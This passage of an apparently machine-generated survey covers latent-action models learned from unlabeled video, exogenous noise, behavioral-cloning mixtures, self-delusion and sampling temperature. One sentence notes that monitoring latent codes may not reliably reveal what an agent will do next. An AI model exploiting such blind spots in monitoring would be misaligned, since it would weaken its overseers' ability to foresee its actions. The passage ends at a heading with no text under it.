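A hand can move any distance in any direction, so a small codebook lumps many different movements together, though it may be enough for a game controller. Much of the work since 2025 has therefore replaced the codebook with continuous codes, which are made of ordinary numbers. *ReLAP* (2026) credits two earlier projects, CoMo and one by Garrido and colleagues, with showing that continuous codes capture finer motion and handle more varied video.

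Continuous codes need a different bottleneck, because even a single number can store unlimited information in its decimal places. *LAPT-Scale* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits the code to 32 numbers and adds random noise to them, which obscures the finer decimal places. It also adds a KL divergence term that penalizes codes for straying from a fixed bell-shaped distribution. This penalty has a weight of only one millionth, so most of the limit on information probably comes from the code's small size.

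Xiang and colleagues compared their continuous codes with quantized ones on human video. The quantized model's predicted frames had roughly 40 times the squared error of the continuous model's. A simple classifier could identify what the person was doing 23 percent of the time from the quantized codes and 71 percent of the time from the continuous ones. But they did not train a robot policy on the quantized codes, so they don't show how much the difference matters for behavior.

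When Schmidt and Jiang removed quantization from LAPO, the model predicted frames much better, but the resulting agents played worse. The unquantized codes had 128 numbers and no noise, so the encoder could pass along far more of the later frame than the action alone. The model with the lowest prediction error therefore doesn't necessarily have the best codes, though continuous codes may well be better for robots.

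### Predicting features instead of pixels

Squared pixel error gives a patch of wall the same weight as a patch of hand, and most frames contain much more wall than hand. *UniVLA* (2025) predicts the later frame's DINOv2 features instead of its pixels. DINOv2 is an image network whose outputs reflect objects and their parts more than exact colors. UniVLA also uses the written instruction to help separate task-related changes from other changes. Its codes depended mainly on the areas around the robot's gripper and the objects it handled. UniVLA's average success on four real-robot tasks was 55.0 percent when the policy was pretrained on a single robot dataset and 81.7 percent when it was pretrained on the full, more varied collection.

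Compressing the frames first can also remove the motion that the codes should capture. When Bruce and colleagues gave Genie's encoder compressed frames instead of raw pixels, the codes had less control over what happened next. Newer methods therefore try to keep information about movement. The model in *WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) predicts how image features and estimated distances from the camera will change, so anything that stays still contributes nothing to the target. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) includes a model that compresses and reconstructs the difference between two frames instead of predicting the next frame.

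Xiang and colleagues keep pixel prediction but add three terms to the loss. One compares the frames using a network trained on human judgments of similarity, another compares DINOv2 features, and the third compares optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves. They repeated the whole process leaving out each term in turn and tested the resulting policies on the hard setting of RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The policy succeeded 89.3 percent of the time with all the terms and 74.2 percent with pixel error alone. Leaving out optical flow lowered the success rate by 11.5 points, although the predicted frames were almost as accurate by the usual measure of prediction quality.

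WALA also changes how the policy uses the codes, by keeping the latent-action model in place while the policy trains on robot actions. The policy must produce codes that resemble the encoder's, that let the predictor forecast what will change, and that contain everything the robot needs to act. Videos without action labels can help train the policy to meet the first two requirements, so they can be mixed with robot demonstrations until training ends. WALA completed 75.2 percent of tasks on RoboCasa-GR1, a simulated household benchmark, compared with 51.2 percent for Liu and colleagues' reproduction of UniVLA. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the codes alone.

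### From single movements to skills

A code that covers two nearby frames describes a small movement, such as a gripper moving slightly to the left, but what people do in a video usually takes longer. *Hierarchical Latent Action Model* (Kim, Pinto and Kim, 2026) introduces HiLAM, a method that groups sequences of codes into skills of varying length. HiLAM uses a pretrained latent-action model to turn each video into a sequence of codes. A second network learns to predict the next code, and it starts a new segment wherever its internal representations of two neighboring codes point in sufficiently different directions. In one example, HiLAM divided a video into segments in which the gripper moved toward a bowl, picked it up, and put it down somewhere else.

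A high-level policy then chooses a skill from the current frame and the instruction, and a low-level policy chooses the movements that carry out that skill. Kim and colleagues pretrained both on short clips of people handling objects, then froze the high-level policy and trained the low-level one on robot demonstrations with real actions.

Kim and colleagues tested HiLAM on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated multi-step tasks. It succeeded 94 percent of the time after training on all 50 demonstrations per task. With a tenth of the demonstrations, it succeeded 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for BAKU, a policy without a hierarchy. Most of the benefit seems to come from the video pretraining. With all the demonstrations, HiLAM scored only 67 percent without pretraining, while BAKU reached 91 percent after pretraining on ordinary latent actions from the same human videos, so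 the hierarchy itself adds about three points. It might add more when demonstrations are scarce, but Kim and colleagues don't report results for a pretrained BAKU in that setting.

### More human video

The main promise of latent actions is that robots could improve just from people filming themselves doing more things. Xiang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They trained LAPT-Scale's latent-action model on 23,300 hours of first-person video of people handling objects, then used it to label cleaner subsets of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 hours. They pretrained a separate policy on each subset, then trained every policy on the same 250 hours of recordings from the target robot, followed by 50 demonstrations of each test task.

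The robot had three tasks, which involved a mouse pad, a pair of headphones and a cup. It attempted each one 20 times, so every figure in the table is an average over 60 trials.

| Source of the labels | No human video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPT-Scale | 55.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| DreamDojo, a latent-action model trained on pixel prediction | 55.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% | 76.7% |
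| Estimated hand motion | 55.0% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 55.0% |

The rise from 55.0 to 85.0 percent, or from 33 to 51 successes in 60 trials, is unlikely to be due to chance. Extra training on the robot data, matching the computation used for human video, gave 53.3 percent, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. The shape of the curve is less certain. The step from 3,000 to 5,000 hours changed the total by only three successes, and on the cup task the success rate fell from 95 to 75 percent. The policies trained on hand motion varied even more, falling from 20 successes in 20 trials to 8 on the same task as the amount of video grew. Xiang and colleagues suggest that errors in hand tracking accumulated, which is plausible, but such swings make it risky to extend any of these trends to 50,000 hours.

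On four harder tasks, LAPT-Scale and π0.5, a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, both succeeded 85 percent of the time under familiar conditions. When objects were in new positions, or the lighting or background changed, LAPT-Scale succeeded 70 to 75 percent of the time and π0.5 only 40 to 50 percent. Pretraining on varied human video may explain this advantage, but the two models differ in more than their pretraining data. All the real-robot tests used a single type of robot.

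### What latent actions offer and what they cost

A latent-action model can use far more kinds of video than an IDM can. VPT's IDM worked because contractors could play the same game with the same controls as the people in the web videos. No contractor can record the motor commands a robot would have needed to fold a shirt the way a person in a video did. A latent action only has to describe the visible change, so one set of codes can cover people and robots with different bodies. When Xiang and colleagues applied a code from one human video to another, the predicted motion of the hands and objects changed while the scene stayed much the same.

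Labeling video with these codes can also take little compute. LAPT-Scale's encoder labels three hours of video per hour on one H200 processor, whereas the Generalist-IDM takes much longer than the video's running time. The encoder also had to be trained once, which took 4,938 processor-hours.

Latent-action models save less labeled data than the phrase "without action labels" suggests. LAPT-Scale used 250 hours of robot recordings, while VPT's labels stopped getting more useful after about 100 hours of contractor data. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the robot recordings taught the policy to control an unfamiliar body as well as to translate codes. Still, a developer who wants an agent for a single game or for ordinary computer work can probably collect enough recordings to train an IDM, whose labels will be key presses rather than latent codes that need translation.

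Latent actions also leave out anything that has no visible effect. An IDM with enough context can infer a copy command from a later paste, but training doesn't push a latent-action model to develop a code for "copy", since the code wouldn't help predict the next frame. Schmidt and Jiang point out that if an action takes effect after a delay, its code also appears late, and the policy learns to imitate the effect at that moment instead of the action that caused it. The codes can also encode movement that the person didn't cause.

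These faults are hard to detect from the training loss. Developers can test an IDM on recordings with known inputs, but with latent actions, a low prediction error may mean either that the codes describe actions well or that they contain too much of the next frame. To tell which, developers need labeled actions or a full test of the finished policy. Some researchers now also use labels while learning the codes. According to *LAFP* (2026), studies have consistently found that labeling around 10 percent of the data markedly improves later imitation. When human video is used to train robots, those labels have to come from the robot's own recordings, because the human videos have none.

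## Do latent actions capture what the person did?

Suppose someone wipes a table while wearing a camera on her head. From one frame to the next, her hand moves a few centimeters, but a child also walks past in the background, a lamp flickers, and the whole picture shifts because she has turned her head. A latent-action model has to predict all of these changes. Its training loss adds up the squared error over the whole picture, so it doesn't favor the movement of the hand.

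Researchers use the term "exogenous noise" for changes that the agent doesn't control. What counts as noise depends on the task. The woman did turn her head, but that movement is noise for a robot arm with a fixed camera. For a robot that walks around with a camera, the same kind of shift in the image is the main sign of what it did.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose a video has only two pixels. At each step, the person's action changes the first by +1 or −1, and a flickering lamp changes the second by +2 or −2, with all four combinations equally likely. A model with only two codes can't describe both changes. If the code records the action, the model predicts the first pixel correctly, but its best guess for the second is no change, which gives a squared error of 2² = 4. If the code records the flicker, the error is only 1² = 1. Training minimizes this error, so the code ends up recording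 the flicker and contains no information about the action.

If the lamp changed its pixel by only ±0.5, recording the action would leave an error of 0.25 and recording the flicker would leave an error of 1, so the model would learn to record the action. With four codes, the model could record both and reduce the error to zero, but each action would then have two codes, one for each change in the lamp.

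### The largest changes win

In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result for linear models, in which every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. They write the later observation as o′ = o + q + ε, where o is the earlier observation, q is the change due to the action and ε is the exogenous noise. The encoder computes the code z = Co + Do′, and the predictor computes ô′ = Ao + Bz. Training fits the matrices A, B, C and D.

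If the changes are uncorrelated with o, the loss reduces to the average of ‖(BD − I)(q + ε)‖², where I is the identity matrix. The loss would be zero if BD equaled I, but BD can preserve only as many directions of change as the code has numbers. The best directions are those found by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method. A code of k numbers keeps the k directions with the greatest variance, whether or not the person caused them. In the two-pixel example, the variances are 1 and 4, so a code with a single number records the flicker.

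The analysis also explains why latent actions can work. When there is no noise, a code with at least as many numbers as the action captures the action completely, even without labels. Independent noise in each pixel does little harm, because it adds the same variance in every direction and so doesn't change which directions vary most. In simulations with 128-number observations and 8-number actions, the codes captured the action almost perfectly even when this noise was half as strong as the action's effect.

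Camera shake and passing people are more harmful because they change many pixels together, which concentrates their variance in a few directions. The codes captured the action first when these changes were half as strong as those caused by the action, but captured these changes first when they were twice as strong. In the latter case, codes of every size included them. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing shaky clips from the training data.

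Real latent-action models are nonlinear, and a deep network can store more in a code than a linear model can. In the two-pixel example, it could encode the sum of the two changes, which is −3, −1, 1 or 3, and recover both changes from that one number. The linear result shows which changes reduce the loss most when encoded, but it doesn't predict exactly what a large network will store.

### Predictable demonstrators

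The PCA result assumes that the action doesn't depend on what the demonstrator sees, which is rarely true of people doing a task well. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider a demonstrator whose action is partly determined by the observation and partly random. The predictor can learn the determined part. For example, if players always turn right at a certain corner, it can predict the turn from the earlier frame without the code. In the simulations, the more predictable the demonstrator was, the less information about the action the code contained.

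This creates a conflict for anyone who wants to imitate experts, because the more random, exploratory recordings that Zhang and colleagues recommend for learning the codes are worse examples of how to do the task. An action decoder that sees the current frame as well as the code could fill in the missing part of the action, but it would have to learn that part from labeled recordings, and latent actions are supposed to reduce the need for them.

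### Noise that depends on the scene

When a lamp dims, the hand changes color along with the wall, and how much each pixel changes depends on where the hand is. Treating noise as a separate quantity added to the picture misses this. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the world into two states, s and ξ. The first covers what the agent can control, and the second covers everything else, such as the lighting, the background and the camera angle. A function h turns both into an observation. The noise is ε = h(s′, ξ′) − h(s′, ξ), the difference that the change in ξ makes to the later observation.

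The average squared size of this noise equals the probability that ξ changes, multiplied by the average squared effect on the observation when it does. Developers can't control how often a lamp flickers in someone else's video, but they can choose image features that respond less to flicker. This is one reason to predict the features of a network such as DINOv2 instead of raw pixels.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, in the linear model, if the noise varies in every direction, a code that ignores the later background never minimizes the loss. The predictor receives only the earlier frame and the code, so any new information about the later background has to come through the code. They call this future leakage.

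To look for leakage in a real model, they used pairs of robot videos that show the same movement with two different robot bodies, one of them simulated. They gave LAPA's encoder a frame with the first robot, followed by the next frame with the second. If the code had described only the movement, the predictor would have shown the first robot a moment later. Instead, it produced a picture resembling the second robot. The match with the correct frame was 7.3 decibels worse than in normal use, or roughly five times the squared error. This shows that the code carried the appearance of the later frame and that the predictor copied it. The test doesn't measure how much harm leakage does in practice, because no robot changes bodies between two frames of a real video.

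Lee and colleagues then retrained LAPA's latent-action model on these robot videos with different additions to the training. They ran a similar comparison on a simulated cheetah running while the colors and camera angle drifted.

| Addition to the training | Robot hand movement that the codes left unexplained | Resemblance to the wrong robot minus resemblance to the right one | Cheetah score |
|---|---|---|---|
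| None | 42% | +0.7 dB | 0.05 |
| Action labels | 12% | −4.0 dB | 0.15 |
| Second recording of the same movement | 36% | −3.2 dB | 0.16 |
| Image features less sensitive to noise | 32% | −3.4 dB | 0.15 |
| Optical flow | Not tested | Not tested | 0.18 |

All three remedies tested on the robot stopped most of the copying, but only the labels made the codes describe the hand's movement well. Preventing leakage therefore isn't enough to get the action into the code. Even with labels, the codes predicted the hand's rotation and the opening of the gripper no better than a constant guess. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset. The cheetah scores vary too much between episodes to rank the remedies.

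### Adding action labels early

LAPO and LAPA learn their codes without labeled actions and use the labels only once the codes are fixed. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) argue against this order in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*. Their method, LAOM, uses a small number of action labels while it learns the codes. The model still predicts the next frame for every clip, but for labeled clips it also predicts the real action from the code.

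In the two-pixel example, suppose training adds to the loss the squared error in predicting the action, multiplied by a weight w. A code that records the flicker has a total loss of 1 + w, because it gives no help in predicting the action. A code that records the action has a total loss of 4, so training favors it once w is greater than 3. If the network applies the same rule to labeled and unlabeled clips, a few labels with enough weight can determine what the codes mean for the whole collection.

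In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, labeling 1 percent of the data made the codes capture the action at noise levels where they failed without labels. Real videos probably need more labels, because a network has to recognize the same action in scenes that look very different. Labels that come only from a robot's recordings may also only partly correct the codes for human video.

### Remedies that don't need recorded actions

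Several methods replace action labels with another training target. The simplest is optical flow. Recording color changes does little to help a code predict flow. But flow also includes the movement of a child in the background and the shift of the whole picture when the camera turns.

*GeoLAM* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the camera problem by subtracting the median movement from the flow, which removes much of the shift shared by the whole picture. The code must also predict three-dimensional movement and changes in surface orientation. A separate pretrained model estimates both from the video, and estimates it marks as unreliable count for less. The encoder compares features from a network that has learned the three-dimensional structure of scenes.

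Xie and colleagues trained GeoLAM's codes on 19,860 hours of human video and tested them on LARYBench, a benchmark that measures how well a simple model can recover robot commands and types of action from the codes. GeoLAM's codes gave an average command error of 0.29, compared with 0.97 for LAPA's codes and 0.60 for a version of LAPA that uses newer image features. These systems differ in many ways, so it is more informative to compare GeoLAM with a version trained without the geometric targets. That version had an error of 0.46. The targets helped much less with recognizing types of action, raising accuracy from 68.8 to 71.2 percent.

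ConLA's extra target comes from its category labels for clips. Dai and colleagues split the encoder's output into two halves and use only the first as the latent action. Training makes the first half more similar for clips in the same category and less similar for clips in different categories. The second half should stay the same when the two frames are swapped, since reversing a clip changes the direction of movement but not the surroundings.

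On SimplerEnv, LAPA's policy succeeded 52.1 percent of the time after training on human video. Adding the categories raised this to 58.4 percent, and the full ConLA method reached 64.6 percent. The test had 96 trials, so the full method succeeded 12 more times than LAPA. ConLA also reports a lead over pretraining on real robot actions, but only by 62 successes to 61, which is better evidence that the two performed similarly than that human video is superior. A coarse label such as "placing" also doesn't specify how far the hand moved or in which direction, so the model still has to learn that from the frames.

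*Relation Before Action* (Zhang, Gao and Xu, 2026) introduces RELACT, a method that adds an intermediate step instead of another target. RELACT uses a pretrained network to compare the two frames and picks out corresponding elements of the scene. It calculates how each pair of elements is related, including their relative positions, and then compresses the changes in these relations into a code. If a cup moves toward a plate, the relation between them changes even if the camera moves at the same time. RELACT also includes a fixed point at the center of the picture so it can register a shift of the whole scene.

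In a robot navigation test, RELACT had a path error of 0.90, compared with 1.30 when the model inferred the code directly from the same pretrained network and 1.32 when it used optical flow. A simple readout of the relations identified which recording a clip came from only 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 17.7 percent for the raw features. But another readout explained only a fifth of the variation in the robot's movement. Both readouts used the intermediate relations, so they don't directly measure what remains in the final code.

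### Letting robot actions shape the codes

WALA gives labeled demonstrations a larger role. The part of its policy that outputs motor commands takes only the policy's own latent actions as input, so training on demonstrations makes those latent actions carry the information the robot needs, even if the codes the model first learned from video lack it.

Liu and colleagues found that WALA's training helps most when labeled data are scarce. On the RoboCasa-GR1 benchmark, WALA succeeded 53.9 percent of the time with a tenth of the labeled demonstrations, compared with 18.1 percent for the same policy without latent-action training. Adding unlabeled videos from the same benchmark raised success by up to 13.9 percentage points.

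Human video also helped on a real robot. The robot had demonstrations of other tasks, but none of moving a piece of bread. After training that included 150 human videos of the bread task, its successes rose from 9 to 24 out of 30. On a harder task, placing two apples on a plate, they rose from 0 to 8.

These results don't show that the codes learned from video were correct. With all the labeled demonstrations, the basic policy succeeded 54.2 percent of the time and WALA 75.2 percent. A version that had to predict visible changes but had no pretrained latent-action model reached 67.8 percent. About two thirds of the improvement may therefore come from learning to predict these changes during policy training, and the rest from codes learned beforehand.

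### The same act in another scene or body

A code that accurately describes a movement in one kitchen may describe a different movement in another. LAPA's codes often failed when the predictor applied them to a different scene. Dai and colleagues report that ConLA's codes for moving up, down, left and right carried over to other scenes, but they show only selected pictures and give no success rate.

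Another test starts with one clip and searches for others with similar codes. Liu and colleagues found that searching with WALA's codes returned clips of similar manipulations with different objects, layouts and backgrounds. They also swapped codes between clips while keeping the current frame fixed, which made the predicted changes wrong. The swap shows that the predictor uses the codes, but not that a code means the same thing everywhere.

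Developers who have two synchronized recordings of the same movement can also train for consistency by making the model use the code from one recording to predict the next frame in the other. Lee and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, this keeps changes common to both recordings and suppresses those that appear in only one. With two camera angles, it should remove the effects of viewpoint. It wouldn't remove the movement of a child who walks through both views, and few web videos come with a synchronized second view.

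Comparing different bodies is harder because the right answer isn't always clear. A person can pinch a cloth between two fingers or gather it with the whole hand, while a simple gripper can only open and close. GeoLAM's codes give some evidence of transfer. Xie and colleagues trained them only on human video but could still use them to classify 68 percent of robot clips correctly. However, a classifier fitted to robot clips could succeed even if grasping had different codes for hands and grippers. A stricter test would fit the classifier on human clips and apply it unchanged to robot clips.

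### Imitating codes of uncertain meaning

A policy trained by behavioral cloning on latent actions can at best learn how often each code follows a given observation. Whether it reproduces the person's behavior depends on how well the codes identify what the person did.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the person always chooses +1 when holding a cup and −1 otherwise, and both situations are equally common. If the model's two codes record only the flicker, a perfectly trained policy matches their distribution by giving each code a probability of one half, with or without the cup, and learns nothing about the person's rule. In the labeled data, each code occurs equally often with both actions, so a decoder given only the code can do no better than chance.

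With four codes, the policy would still split its probability equally between the two lamp changes, but whenever the person held the cup, both of the codes it chose from would stand for +1. The decoder could translate either one correctly, so the agent would behave as the person did. Irrelevant information in a code therefore doesn't harm imitation as long as the code also identifies the action and the decoder can ignore the rest. It does harm imitation when the code contains it instead of the action, or when the decoder has too few labeled examples to separate the action from the irrelevant information.

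Researchers can check latent action codes against recorded actions for robots and simulations, but usually not for the human videos they most want to use. A robot's success doesn't show that the codes capture what the person did, because its skill may come from the labeled demonstrations or from learning to predict visible changes. A policy pretrained on latent actions from human video has learned which visible changes tend to follow which scenes. That can be a useful start for a robot, but such a policy is weaker evidence of human-like behavior than one trained on accurately inferred key presses. For the same reason, monitoring the codes may not reliably show what the agent is about to do.

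## Whose behavior does a prior trained on many people represent?

Even if every inferred action were correct, the recordings would still come from thousands of people with different skills and goals. Behavioral cloning learns a mixture of all their behavior, and the mixture shifts as the game goes on. The resulting policy may play like an expert one minute and a beginner the next, and its play over a whole game may not resemble that of anyone in the recordings.

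### A weighted mixture

Suppose k people made the recordings. Person i follows the policy π_i, and h stands for everything the agent has observed so far. The policy with the lowest cloning loss is then

π(a | h) = P(1 | h) π_1(a | h) + … + P(k | h) π_k(a | h),

where P(i | h) is the probability that a recording with the history h came from person i. At the start of a game, these weights depend on how many recordings each person contributed, so someone who uploaded a thousand videos counts as much as a thousand people who uploaded one each. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, use a similar formula for language models and stress that such a model imitates a group, not a person.

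After each new action, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of person i by the probability that this person would have taken that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose experts and beginners are equally common, and that experts make the right move 90 percent of the time and beginners 50 percent. At first, the policy makes the right move 70 percent of the time. After five right moves in a row, the odds that the player is an expert are (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19 to 1, and the policy's rate rises to 88 percent. After five wrong moves instead, the player is almost certainly a beginner, and the rate falls to about 50 percent.

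A chess model behaves similarly. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained a network to predict the next character in the records of 16 million online games. The network learned to estimate the players' skill without being given their ratings. A simple classifier using the network's internal activity distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for an untrained network.

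The model won 69.6 percent of its games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, but only 16.7 percent when each game opened with 20 random moves. The classifier rated the player as weak in 99.4 percent of games with such openings. When Karvonen shifted the model's activity toward the pattern typical of strong players' games, its win rate after random openings rose to 43.2 percent. The model could evidently have played better after random openings, but it was predicting a weak player's moves.

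### Key combinations that nobody uses

A policy can fit the mixture only if it can represent combinations of actions. In VPT's example, players are equally likely to walk forward while attacking or to step left while dropping an item, so they press each of the four keys half of the time. A policy that chooses each key independently therefore gives all 2⁴ = 16 combinations the same probability. Players use only 2 of these combinations, and the other 14 include pressing all four keys at once and pressing none.

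VPT solves this problem for the keys by choosing a whole key combination at once. That choice also includes whether the mouse moves, but the policy chooses the direction separately. If half of the players attack while turning left and the other half jump while turning right, the policy can still attack while turning right.

A more complete solution is to choose the parts of an action one at a time, so that each choice depends on the earlier ones. Baker and colleagues suggested this for future work, and *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) uses it for an agent that plays many 3D games. In the VPT example, such a policy would press "forward" half of the time, and whenever it did, it would always add "attack" and never add "left" or "drop".

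### Who ends up in the recordings

The weights in the mixture also depend on which videos the developers collect. Baker and colleagues searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for dummies" and "how to play minecraft", which mostly return tutorials and series that begin in a new world. People who make such videos perform for an audience, so they may play more deliberately than people who play alone.

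Other choices removed whole kinds of play. The researchers rejected videos with words such as "multiplayer" or "timelapse" in the title or description, so the policy learned little about how people treat other players. They kept only survival-mode footage, which left out people who build with unlimited supplies in creative mode. They also removed footage with the player's face on screen, which probably reduced the share of professional streamers.

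The largest edit concerned idleness. People press no keys and leave the mouse still in 35 percent of steps, perhaps because they are waiting for something in the game or have stepped away from the computer. An early version of the cloned policy was often idle for more than 95 percent of steps. Baker and colleagues don't explain why, but choosing keys separately may have contributed, since it also led to more idling in their later comparison.

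Removing idle steps generally helped and increased every kind of crafting the researchers measured. They trained their largest models with all idle steps removed, but later tests slightly favored removing only runs of three or more idle steps, possibly because very short pauses can be part of an action. A double click in a Minecraft menu, for example, consists of a click, a step without a click and another click. Either way, the policy imitates an edited version of the players' behavior, with nearly all of the waiting removed.

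### Selecting one kind of player

Developers can shift the mixture by cloning further on a narrower set of recordings. Baker and colleagues tried this with the opening minutes of web videos with descriptions such as "new world" or "episode 1". The policy then made more crafting tables, collected 4.3 times as many logs and made 6.1 times as many planks, but it didn't do anything new.

They also trained the policy on about 420 hours of recordings in which contractors had ten minutes to build a simple house. Many of the contractors spent the first two minutes making tools. After this training, the policy made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began to make wooden and stone tools. Taken at face value, that is an increase from 0.19 tables an hour to about 40, which is more than any player needs and more than seven times the contractors' rate in ordinary play. The recordings covered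 only the start of a game, which may be why the policy kept repeating what people do then.

The house-building recordings probably didn't teach these skills on their own. When the researchers pretrained models on different amounts of video and then trained each on the house-building recordings, only the one pretrained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. That model was also the largest, so the amount of video may not be the only cause. But the result suggests the house-building recordings partly brought out skills the model had already learned from web video.

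Players often say what they are about to do, so their words offer another way to select a behavior. Baker and colleagues trained a version of the policy on about 17,000 hours of video with captions, giving it the text from around each 30-second stretch. They then tested it with seven sentences, running 1,000 five-minute games for each. The agent traveled farther with "I'm going to explore" than with most of the other sentences. Sentences about seeds, wood and dirt led it to collect more of those items.

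The text had much less influence on rarer or more difficult activities. It failed to make the agent hunt or gather flowers, and videos of the agent's play gave no convincing sign that it tried to build a house when prompted to. When the agent was prompted to make a wooden pickaxe but had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one. Almost any player would do the same, because the stone pickaxe is better. Suppose 19 out of 20 players make the stone pickaxe, and players who go on to make the wooden one are four times as likely to say the sentence in the prompt. Hearing that sentence then raises the probability of a wooden pickaxe only from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 6. In this kind of training, the policy learns to use a caption as evidence of what the player will do next rather than as an order.

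Developers can also train on recordings labeled with their outcomes, then ask the policy for actions that lead to success. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can lead to overly cautious play. In its example, a player chooses between a diamond and a heart three times. Choosing the diamond all three times always wins. A game that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and all other games lose.

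If the recorded players chose at random, a quarter of all games were won after starting with a heart, and only an eighth were won with three diamonds, so two thirds of the winning games started with a heart. A policy that imitates winners also starts with a heart two thirds of the time, although it would win every time if it started with a diamond. Its first move reflects the chance that an ordinary player would make a mistake later. If developers repeatedly retrain the policy on its own games and have it imitate the winning ones, the share of games that start with a diamond rises from one third to one half, then to two thirds, and eventually approaches 100 percent. By then, the policy is imitating itself rather than the people in the recordings.

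### Actions based on hidden information

People also act on information that a recording leaves out. A Minecraft player may hear a zombie and turn around, but VPT's policy receives only the picture. If a zombie often appears after such a turn, the policy can learn to prepare for a fight after turning, and may do so even when it turned by chance and no zombie is there.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without being told where the prize was, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. So when the model chooses a box itself, it predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance of one is one half.

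The same mistake can stop an agent from learning from experience. In a simulation by Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75 percent of the time and the other four pay out 25 percent of the time. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. An imitator that doesn't know which machine is best starts with a probability of 20 percent for each.

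Suppose the imitator happens to play machine 3. An expert who played machine 3 would probably have done so because it was the best, so the imitator's probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 60 percent before it sees the result. If the machine then pays nothing, the probability falls only to 33 percent, which is still higher than at the start. If the imitator had not mistaken its own choice for evidence, the probability would have fallen to 8 percent. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the imitator settled on a wrong machine twice. When the researchers made it learn only from the payouts, it found the best machine in all three runs.

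An agent can benefit from inferring a hidden fact from its own past actions when the fact is only about the person, such as a plan to visit a village. If the agent infers the plan from its first steps, it continues in the same direction instead of starting something else. The inference goes wrong when the hidden fact also affects what happens in the world, as the position of the prize does. For example, a person using a computer may type an account number from memory. An imitator that doesn't know the number may type a plausible one and carry on as if it were correct, because the numbers in the recordings usually were.

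Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when observations reveal most of what the expert knows. A Minecraft screen shows a great deal, and an empty field in the next frames rules out the imaginary zombie. But filtering left some stretches of VPT's video only a few seconds long, and these may not include the moment when a player discovered a cave or hid a chest. Some agents also receive their past actions directly. *Cortex* (2026) describes one, a game-playing model called P2P that also trains on a small number of human corrections.

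In principle, the problem is solved if the agent acts and an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done in the same situation. Recorded video can't provide these corrections, because the person in it can't respond to the agent's mistakes. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) instead trains a second model to infer the hidden facts, both from the expert's recordings and while the agent acts. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that several such methods assume the hidden facts stay the same throughout an episode. That may be true of a prize's position, but not of the position of a zombie, which moves.

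### Outperforming every demonstrator

A mixture of people can play better than any one of them. Suppose three players each make the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise blunder, each with a different blunder. The mixture gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2. A policy that samples from these probabilities makes the best move 40 percent of the time, as each player does, while one that always takes the most probable move makes it every time.

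Developers can move between these two extremes by changing the sampling temperature, τ. A common method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while at 0.1 the best move in the example has a probability of 99.7 percent. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators. They also prove that, at a temperature of 1, a perfectly cloned policy can't beat the best person if every person has the same weight in every situation, because its average reward is the average of theirs.

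They tested this with chess models, each trained on games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6 percent of the time at that temperature, compared with 22.6 percent at a temperature of 1. Most of the benefit came from relatively few positions, which fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders.

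The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the players' moves were too similar. In common positions, choices varied less in this set of games than in the two sets with lower rating limits. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. The researchers also point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't.

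A vote fails when people share the same mistake, but a policy that imitates a mixture of people can still outperform the individuals in it if those who know more about a situation also appear in it more often. For example, most people who upload a tutorial on complicated machines in Minecraft probably know how to build them. A cloned policy would then imitate good builders when it builds and good fighters when it fights, even when sampled at a temperature of 1. Abreu and colleagues proved a version of this claim for two experts. They also tested both ideas by training a language model on invented facts from simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. It also did well when each expert wrote mostly about what they knew. Real demonstrators often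 make the same errors, and many make videos about things they do badly.

Low-temperature sampling may also work less well in a game like Minecraft than in chess, because a chess player has to move and a Minecraft player can do nothing. If pressing nothing is the most common choice at a given step, a policy that always takes the most probable action stands still, and it may keep standing still if nothing else on the screen changes.

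### Careless and harmful conduct

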